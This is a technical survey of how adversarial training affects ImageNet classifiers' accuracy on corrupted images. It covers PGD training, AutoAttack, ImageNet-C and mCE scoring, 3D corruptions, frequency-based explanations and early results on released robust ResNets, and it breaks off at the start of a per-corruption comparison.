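# Corruption accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models

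## Adversarial training and the corruption benchmarks

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to keep their predicted label when a picture is changed slightly in a way meant to cause an error. Corruption accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly after ordinary damage such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Researchers often measure both kinds of robustness on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories whose 50,000 validation images serve as a common test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, treat resistance to corruption as an average-case property and resistance to adversarial changes as a worst-case one. An adversarial change depends on the classifier under attack, whereas ordinary damage such as fog does not.

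Adversarial training hardens ImageNet models against worst-case changes to an image, but these models usually do worse on corrupted images than standard models of the same design. The two kinds of model often also differ in training recipe, pretraining data and accuracy on undamaged images, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

### The adversarial training objective

A standard classifier learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predicted label probabilities move away from the correct label. Adversarial training puts a second optimization inside this one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write the problem as

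$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; \max_{\hat{x}:\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y; w)$$

Here $x$ is a training image with label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the training data, $w$ denotes the weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inner maximization searches the neighbourhood of $x$ for the altered image $\hat{x}$ on which the loss is highest under the current weights. The outer minimization then changes the weights to lower the loss on $\hat{x}$. The label stays the same because the change is assumed to be too small to alter what the image shows.

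The bound $\epsilon$, or perturbation radius, limits the size of the change to an image, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ defines how to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single number in the image, while the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual setting for ImageNet is an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, so each of a pixel's three colour values may change by at most four levels. An ℓ2 bound allows a few pixels to change a lot as long as the rest barely change. Radii under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values, and changing every one by the full 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

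No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the usual approach is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\hat{x}_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_t, y; w))\big)$$

Each step computes how the loss responds to every colour value, moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Liu and colleagues take three steps with $\alpha = 2\epsilon/3$, which is enough to move a value by $2\epsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with three steps takes roughly four times as much computation as a standard one. Liu and colleagues give this extra computation as the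 reason they ran adversarial training on only four families of architecture.

### Robust accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers attack the model and measure the fraction of images it still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations, and a weak attack can greatly overestimate robustness.

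To limit this problem, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on the margin between the model's outputs for competing labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

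According to the documentation of RobustBench, software maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 reaches 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy. A much larger adversarially trained model, a Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, reaches 78.92% and 59.56%. Because the best robust models now beat a standard ResNet-50 even on clean images, the old ResNets alone are a poor basis for judging how adversarial training affects corruption accuracy.

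Five model families are relevant here. ResNet, the oldest, is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Its shortcut connections carry signals past some of its layers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design choices from transformers, including larger filters and fewer normalization layers. ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into square patches and uses self-attention, a learned weighting, to relate each patch to all the others. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so later layers work on a coarser grid. XCiT applies attention across feature channels instead of patches, which reduces the computation needed for large images.

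Liu and colleagues included all five in ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 ImageNet models. The models they adversarially trained themselves range from a ViT-S with 21 million parameters to a ConvNeXt-L with 189 million. They took the adversarially trained XCiTs from Debenedetti and colleagues, and several of the robust ResNets from earlier public releases.

### ImageNet-C

The standard test of corruption accuracy is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. They fall into four groups:

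- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Each corruption has five severities, from barely visible to very strong, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. Papers do not always group the corruptions in the same way. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of corruption robustness, puts brightness in the digital group, so a "weather" average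 may cover different corruptions in different papers.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. They allow extra training data and other kinds of distortion, and provide four more corruptions for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. These rules allow adversarial training because none of the 15 test corruptions is a worst-case perturbation.

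The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_c(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. Then

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})}$$

AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves only as a yardstick. Some corruptions are harder than others, and dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to put them on a common footing. On Gaussian noise, for instance, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a standard ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80% on this noise, which means that it makes 80% as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its actual error rate is 0.80 × 88.6% = 70.9%, and its accuracy is 29.1%. The same arithmetic for one corruption from each group gives:

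| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's actual error | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

### Why 1 − mCE is not an accuracy

Liu and colleagues report 1 − mCE instead of mCE so that higher is better, as in the other columns of their tables. The standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and so scores 23.3. This score is easy to confuse with the percentage of corrupted images classified correctly, which is higher. Converting all 15 published corruption errors back to ordinary error rates, as above, and averaging them gives the ResNet-50 an accuracy of about 39.0%. RobustBench, which uses the plain average accuracy over corruptions and severities, lists a standard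 ResNet-50 at 39.48%.

1 − mCE and average accuracy also have different zero points. AlexNet scores 0 on 1 − mCE by construction, yet it labels about 21% of the corrupted images correctly. SqueezeNet, a small network with an mCE of 104.4%, scores −4.4 and has an average accuracy of about 18%. If two models' errors differ by the same amount on every corruption, one point of 1 − mCE corresponds to about 0.79 points of average accuracy, because AlexNet's average error is 78.9%. No single conversion factor exists when the difference varies by corruption.

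When two models differ unevenly across corruptions, average accuracy and mCE can rank them in opposite orders. A percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as a point on impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%. If model B's error is 10 points lower than model A's on impulse noise, 8 points higher on brightness, and the same on everything else, B's average accuracy is higher by 2/15, or 0.13 points. But B's mCE is also higher, and so worse, by (8/56.5 − 10/92.3)/15, or 0.22 points.

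The gains and losses from adversarial training can differ sharply from one corruption to the next. The RobustBench documentation gives an example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories. Under the heaviest fog, a standard model labels 74.4% of a sample correctly, while three ℓ∞-robust models label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Averaged over all the corruptions, though, adversarial training helps on that dataset. An assessment of these models can therefore depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes and how it weights them.

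Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate in the mCE formula with its increase over the error on clean images. This measures how much accuracy a model loses under corruption. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, because its clean accuracy is much higher and it has more accuracy to lose. The relative score therefore favors models with low clean accuracy, and adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy than their standard counterparts. Effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on corrupted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts, is another attempt to separate degradation from low clean accuracy.

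### ImageNet-3DCC

ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore the depth of the scene. Its motion blur, for example, smears a nearby fence and a distant hill equally, unlike the blur from a moving camera. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo et al., 2022) introduced corruptions that account for scene geometry. ImageNet photographs have no depth information, so Kar and colleagues estimated it with MiDaS, a neural network that predicts depth from a single image.

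Fog is the simplest example. The standard optical model sets the colour of the foggy image at pixel $x$ to

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean colour, $A$ is the colour of the light that the fog scatters, $d(x)$ is the estimated depth and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. With $\beta = 0.5$, an object at depth 1 keeps 61% of its light and an object at depth 4 keeps only 14%. The foreground stays recognizable while the background disappears, as in real fog. A classifier that relies on the background loses more from this than one that relies on the object.

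The full collection has 20 corruptions. The ImageNet version in RobustBench has 12: near and far focus, two kinds of motion blur, fog, flash, low light, camera sensor noise, colour quantization, bit errors and two kinds of video compression. Low light, camera sensor noise and colour quantization use only the image's colours, not its depth.

Comparing results with the older benchmark also requires matching severities. Kar and colleagues matched them with SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images are in structure. Where a 3D corruption has a direct counterpart in the older set, they tuned each of its five levels until the average SSIM between clean and damaged images equalled that of the counterpart. They kept the other corruptions within a similar range. They describe this calibration for their first dataset, which was built on Taskonomy's indoor scenes. SSIM is only a proxy for difficulty,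 because two kinds of damage with equal SSIM need not be equally hard to classify.

To test how much the estimated depth distorts the results, Kar and colleagues used 1,280 corrupted images from Replica, a dataset with true depth. They produced three of the corruptions once from the true depth and once from the MiDaS estimate. The errors of a network that predicts surface orientation correlated at 0.79 between the two versions. This is decent support for using estimated depth, although the network was not a classifier and the scenes were not ImageNet photographs.

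For classifiers, Kar and colleagues computed the mCE on ImageNet-3DCC, again using AlexNet as the baseline. The general trends resemble those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, ANT, a training method based on noise, has a better mCE than the augmentation method AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform similarly on ImageNet-3DCC. A method's advantage on ImageNet-C can therefore be partly specific to the corruptions in that benchmark.

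### Later suites and the models they cover

Other researchers have tried to avoid the ImageNet-C corruptions altogether. According to Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-C-bar consists of the ten corruptions that look least like those in ImageNet-C, including Perlin noise, sparkles, checkerboards and the rippling light patterns that water casts. It is meant to identify methods that do well on ImageNet-C because their training distortions resemble the test corruptions.

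*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generates new images with a diffusion model instead of corrupting existing ones. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, each at five severities. Six of the shifts are weather or airborne dust, and eight are changes of style such as cartoon or tattoo. The paper's main finding about method is that the ranking of models can change with severity, so a single average hides real differences. The same caution applies to ImageNet-C scores, which are also averaged over severities.

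Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make the more basic objection that ImageNet-C no longer tests anything unfamiliar for many recent models. These models learn from enormous collections of web images, such as LAION, that already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li and colleagues compared the image features of LAION with those of each benchmark using FID, a distance between two sets of images, and found about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. LAION-C applies six highly artificial distortions, including mosaics of other pictures, scattered stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, to images from 16 broad categories. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so they rank some models differently.

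The objection applies to comparisons between standard and adversarially trained models. If only the standard model was trained on web images, part of the difference on ImageNet-C may come from its exposure to blurred and compressed images rather than from adversarial training.

The newer suites have so far produced few results for ℓp-robust models. None of the more than 40 classifiers in CNS-Bench's full results table is adversarially trained, nor are any of the 16 vision networks in LAION-C's main results. Wang and colleagues ran ImageNet-C-bar on popular pretrained networks, which suits a survey of architectures better than a study of adversarial training. The RobustBench leaderboard that includes ImageNet-3DCC contains one ℓ∞-robust model, a Wide-ResNet-50-2 (a ResNet-50 with wider layers) from Salman and colleagues. For the large modern models, the evidence comes mainly from ImageNet-C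 and is subject to the peculiarities of its score.

### An error in the preprocessing

Scores on a fixed benchmark can vary with how the images are prepared. These classifiers usually take 224×224-pixel images, and clean ImageNet photographs are usually resized to 256 pixels and then cropped to the central 224. The ImageNet-C files are already 224×224, but RobustBench resized and cropped them anyway until May 2022.

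An unnecessary preprocessing step enlarged every corrupted image by a seventh and then cropped its border, almost a quarter of its area. The enlargement also blended neighbouring pixels, which slightly altered the noise that Hendrycks and Dietterich had specified. When Croce and colleagues removed the step, the top two entries on the ImageNet corruption leaderboard changed places.

The swap in order shows that the error did not affect all models equally. It could therefore also change a comparison between a standard and an adversarially trained model, even when both went through the same faulty pipeline. RobustBench corruption scores from before May 2022 do not belong in the same table as later ones, and a difference of a point or two between scores from separate papers may come only from differences in image handling.

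### The corruption gap

The corruption gap is the quantity that all this measurement is for. It is the corruption score of the standard peer, a standardly trained model of the same architecture and size, minus the score of the adversarially trained model:

$$\text{corruption gap} = S(\text{standard peer}) - S(\text{adversarially trained model})$$

A positive gap means the adversarially trained model does worse. The score $S$ can be average accuracy or 1 − mCE, as long as it is the same measure for both models. In ARES-Bench, the standard ResNet-50 scores 23.3 on 1 − mCE and Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained one scores 15.3, a gap of 8.0 points. By the rough conversion above, that is about 6 points of average accuracy.

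RobustBench lists the ℓ∞-robust Wide-ResNet-50-2 at 36.09% average corruption accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 at 39.48%. The robust model is also larger, so the 3.4-point gap does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Its peer is a standard Wide-ResNet-50-2, which the leaderboard does not list. That model would probably score higher than the standard ResNet-50, so adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than 3.4 points.

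Standard models with the same architecture and size can still differ widely in corruption accuracy. Liu and colleagues include two standard versions of ViT-B. The one trained on ImageNet alone scores 34.3 on 1 − mCE, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, scores 57.5. Choosing one over the other as the baseline changes the gap between standard and adversarially trained ViT-B by 23 points, so a reported gap means little without both models' training recipes and data.

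A positive gap is also not obvious in advance. Some argue that errors under random noise and adversarial examples have a common cause, in which case adversarial training should help with at least the noise corruptions. Something like this seems to happen on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network that has 76.78% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 73.46% for the standard model, even though its clean accuracy is much lower (85.32% compared with 94.78%). The two networks are similar but not identical in size. On ImageNet, the robust ResNets are less accurate than the standard ones on both clean and corrupted images.

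The corruption gap may be a result of large images and a thousand classes, or it may reflect the models that researchers tested first. Those were fairly small ResNets with plain training recipes, no extra data and a perturbation radius chosen for resisting attacks. Researchers have since adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers with several times as many parameters, using stronger recipes and pretrained starting weights, and robust accuracy at 4/255 has risen from about 35% to almost 60%. This raises the question of whether the corruption gap closes as robust accuracy improves.

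## Why resistance to small perturbations might carry over to corruptions

If adversarial examples and errors on corrupted images have the same cause, the corruption gap should close as robust accuracy improves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they do, at least for random noise. Their argument concerns the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where a classifier's label changes. An adversarial attack searches for the closest point across this boundary, while the error rate in noise measures how often random noise moves an image to the wrong side of it.

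### Noise and a flat boundary

Treat an image as a point whose coordinates are its colour values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds an independent random number, typically about as large as $\sigma$, to each coordinate. Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified image is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Then only movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. The part of the noise that points in this direction is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many coordinates the image has. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the noise crosses it with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

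$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.08$ the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.19 from the image. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values, so this distance is about 31 before clipping to the valid colour range. An error rate of 1% on noisy copies therefore implies an adversarial example more than 160 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

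The relation also works in the other direction, which is why resistance to small perturbations might carry over to corruptions. If adversarial training moved the flat boundary from a distance of 0.19 to 0.37, the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked how well it holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example with $\sigma = 0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded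 at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the errors found by adding noise are not always the closest ones.

The only adversarially trained network in this comparison was a CIFAR-10 one, because no robust ImageNet model was publicly available at the time. Adversarial training increased both its distance to the boundary and the noise it could tolerate. But the network's boundary was further away than its performance in noise would predict, and it deviated from the formula more than any other network. So even on small images, some of the added distance did not bring robustness to noise. Training on Gaussian noise, by contrast, had a larger effect on noise tolerance than on distance.

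Failed defenses provide some indirect support for the link. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that had made attacks harder to compute without removing the errors near the original images. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

### What the isoperimetric bound proves

Ford and colleagues also bound the distance to the nearest error without assuming a flat boundary. They use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far typical points of a Gaussian distribution can be from a set of given probability. If a classifier gets a share $\mu < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when the boundary is flat. At $\sigma = 0.08$ and an error rate of 1%, at least half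 of the noisy copies are within 0.19 of an error for any classifier.

A classifier must be accurate on noisy images to be adversarially robust around them. With $\sigma = 0.6$, for example, a median distance of 5 from a noisy image to the nearest error requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$.

However, the theorem measures distance from the noisy images, whereas adversarial training and AutoAttack normally start from clean ones. A large distance from a clean image to the nearest error does not guarantee a low error rate in noise. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of 5 from a clean image, which is excellent adversarial robustness by ImageNet standards, and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ moves the image by about 31, so the classifier would get practically every noisy copy wrong. The theorem still holds, because the noisy copies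 are themselves errors and their median distance to the nearest error is zero.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, show that if the curvature of the decision boundary is small enough, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$ times the adversarial distance. They measure curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side. The smaller the ball at the tightest point, the greater the curvature. The limit on the curvature is inversely proportional to both $n$ and the adversarial distance, so adversarial training that doubles the distance halves the curvature allowed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it may still do well in noise.

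*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, shows that real decision boundaries are strongly curved in some cross-sections near an image and flat in others. In random cross-sections, the boundary is usually far from the image.

Ford and colleagues also found that the transfer failed completely for an adversarially trained classifier on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. Such a network can become robust to small ℓ∞ changes by thresholding its input, which turns nearly black pixels black and nearly white ones white, and this one appeared to do so. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. With random black pixels the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Thresholding is less useful on colour photographs, where intermediate values carry information, but the example shows that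 a network can become more robust to small perturbations while becoming less robust to noise.

### The size of corruptions and the training radius

Corruptions are large compared with the perturbations used in training. The public robust ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, examined have ℓ2 radii of up to 5 and ℓ∞ radii of up to 8/255. Here are some lengths for a 224×224 image, ignoring clipping:

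| Change to the image | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Perturbation at the two largest public ℓ2 training radii | 3 and 5 |
| Largest perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 | 31 |
| Increase of 0.1 in every colour value | 39 |

Adversarial training may still matter for mild noise, even though such noise is far outside the region it covers, because only the component towards the boundary counts. Noise of length 31 spreads over 150,528 directions and typically moves the image by only about 0.08 in any one of them, while an adversarial perturbation of length 3 can point straight at the boundary. If the boundary is flat and more than 3 away, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ would have to move the image over 37 standard deviations towards it to cross, which never happens in practice.

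Other corruptions are not random in this way. Raising every colour value by 0.1 moves the image further than the noise does, but it does not affect a classifier whose output does not depend on overall brightness. If a tenth of the shift pointed towards the boundary, however, it would move the image by 3.9 in that direction, which is more than a training radius of 3. The distance between clean and corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to which corruptions a robust model can handle.

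An ℓ∞ radius is even harder to translate into noise tolerance. Suppose a flat decision boundary just touches the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 around an image. If the label depends equally on every colour value, the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, and noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ almost never crosses it. If the label depends on a single colour value, the distance is only 4/255, or about 0.016, and the same noise crosses the boundary 42% of the time. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes.

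In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training within a tiny ℓ2 ball can improve robustness far outside it. They compared this with training on Gaussian noise, whose samples nearly all lie close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Noise training lowers the average loss on that sphere but does not guarantee a low loss inside it. A network trained only on images with $\sigma = 0.05$ noise had its lowest loss near that noise level and higher loss on both cleaner and noisier images. Mixing in clean images largely fixed this. Adversarial training did not have this problem because it lowers the worst loss anywhere in the ball. This helps explain why it could be useful beyond its radius, although the benefit depends on choosing a small radius.

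### The frequency argument

The geometric argument treats all directions alike and applies mainly to noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) offers an explanation that covers other corruptions and predicts losses as well as gains. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as broad shapes and lighting, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so noise overwhelms fine detail first. Blur also affects fine detail, by removing it.

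Standard networks use high-frequency detail in images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images with the low frequencies filtered out, and some reached 50% accuracy using patterns that people can barely see. Because these patterns are faint, a small perturbation can overwrite them, which makes them unreliable during adversarial training. A network that learns to depend on low frequencies instead should do better under noise and blur, but worse when a corruption alters the low frequencies, since it has less other information to use.

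To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. They then added random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 8, restricted to part of the spectrum. With noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

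The results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fit the argument well for noise and less well for blur. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 67.7% to 82.8% under shot noise and from 56.8% to 80.2% under glass blur. But it made almost no difference under motion blur (80.8% and 80.5%) and slightly lowered accuracy under defocus blur, from 84.6% to 83.6%. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, while the mCE, measured relative to the standard network, worsened from 100 to 108.

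Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies. This fits the accuracy losses of robust CIFAR-10 models, which are large in fog and smaller under reduced contrast (from 82.3% to 77.0%). But frequency cannot fully explain these losses, because training on random noise with the same spectrum as fog also reduced accuracy on the heaviest fog, from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. This raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and under glass blur from 41.9% to 52.2%, but not under zoom blur. The same pattern can therefore occur on large images, but they did not test whether adversarial training produces it on ImageNet.

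### Low-pass tests on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues supply part of the missing evidence with a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff. For each image that a model classifies correctly, they raised the cutoff step by step and recorded the lowest one at which the model gave the right label. Their measure of frequency bias is the average of these cutoffs. A lower value means the model needs less fine detail.

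| Architecture | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 |

The value falls in all five families, so the shift towards low frequencies is not limited to small images or old ResNets. The drop ranges from 9.3 for the ResNet-50 to 2.9 for the XCiT-L. The models are not compared on exactly the same images, because each average covers only the images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarially trained models classify fewer images correctly, and those may be easier ones that need less detail anyway. The test also measures how much detail a model can do without, not how well it performs when noise replaces that detail.

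Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a direct link between frequency and corruption accuracy in 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They measured how much of its clean accuracy each model keeps when only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies remain in the images. A standard ResNet-50 keeps 63%, and one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 keeps 75%. Keeping a higher share correlates with lower accuracy on the study's robustness benchmarks, which include ImageNet-C, among the adversarially trained models, but with higher accuracy among the others.

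The negative trend does not prove that depending on low frequencies is harmful. A larger training radius raises the low-frequency share but also lowers clean accuracy, which could account for the trend. The model with the highest low-frequency share, 84%, has the best ImageNet-C accuracy of the 48. It is a standard model trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. It also keeps 9% of its clean accuracy on high frequencies alone, compared with 1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and almost nothing for the adversarially trained models. Good use of low frequencies seems compatible with high corruption accuracy, at least when the model can also use the rest of the spectrum.

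### Predictions for ImageNet-C

The geometric and frequency arguments both imply that an adversarially trained model should be more accurate than its standard counterpart under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. ImageNet-C is an imperfect test of this because its creators saved the corrupted images as JPEG files, which changes the noise. Ford and colleagues measured the effect with Inception v3, an older convolutional network. Training on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they corrupted the images in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published files. A model with a small gain on the benchmark could therefore have a large gain on uncompressed noise.

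Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression mostly damage fine detail. Only the frequency argument makes a clear prediction for them, which is again a gain. It predicts a loss for corruptions that alter low frequencies. Both effects should grow with the training radius as the model relies less on fine detail, so the average score depends on the radius as well as on the mix of corruptions. The corruption gap should be negative for some corruptions and positive for others. If adversarially trained models instead lose by a similar amount on nearly everything, including noise, their lower clean accuracy is a more likely cause than the frequencies they use.

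## Publicly released robust ResNets

The first tests of these predictions on full-size ImageNet used a few models, mostly ResNets, that other groups had already trained and published. Kireev and colleagues point out that these tests were limited because they used each model at the perturbation radius its creators had picked, without adjusting the radius for corruptions.

### The released models

Xie and colleagues released a "feature denoising" ResNet-152 in 2019. It has extra layers that smooth its internal feature maps, because adversarial perturbations show up there as noise. Its ℓ∞ training radius was 16/255, four times the usual one, although Liu and colleagues give 8/255 in an appendix. Xie and colleagues also released a ResNet-152 without the denoising layers and a denoising ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant that splits its layers into parallel groups.

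Robustness, a Python library that Engstrom and colleagues published in 2019, comes with three adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Two were trained with ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255, and the third with an ℓ2 radius of 3. Because the models share an architecture and a codebase, their radii can be compared fairly cleanly.

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues published a ResNet-50 trained with a method they called "free" adversarial training. It uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, which avoids most of the extra computation PGD requires.

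Salman and colleagues released the largest collection in 2020, having trained the models to test whether robust models make better starting points for other tasks. They trained ResNets and Wide-ResNets over a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii. Most later comparisons use the ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained at 4/255.

### The first ImageNet-C results

Evidence for a link between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness was mixed when Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested some of these models in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Ford and colleagues had seen gains on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported a gain on a small-image version of ImageNet from adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. But later work showed that logit pairing does not make models adversarially robust, so that gain was weak evidence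 for the link.

Rusak and colleagues measured average accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files. They also reported an average without the three noise corruptions, because their own method trains on noise and would have an advantage on them.

| Model | ImageNet-C | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50, Shafahi and colleagues | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 45.0% | 47.9% |
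| ResNet-152, feature denoising | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet, standard | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial training | 22.2% | 23.1% |

Both robust ResNets are about 10 points less accurate than their standard counterparts. Leaving out noise barely changes the gap for the ResNet-50 but widens it to 12 points for the ResNet-152.

The AlexNet was trained with universal adversarial training, in which a single perturbation has to work on every image. Such a perturbation is a much weaker attack than one fitted to each image. The model's average corruption accuracy rose slightly if the noise corruptions are included and fell slightly if they are not.

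The results for individual corruptions are more informative:

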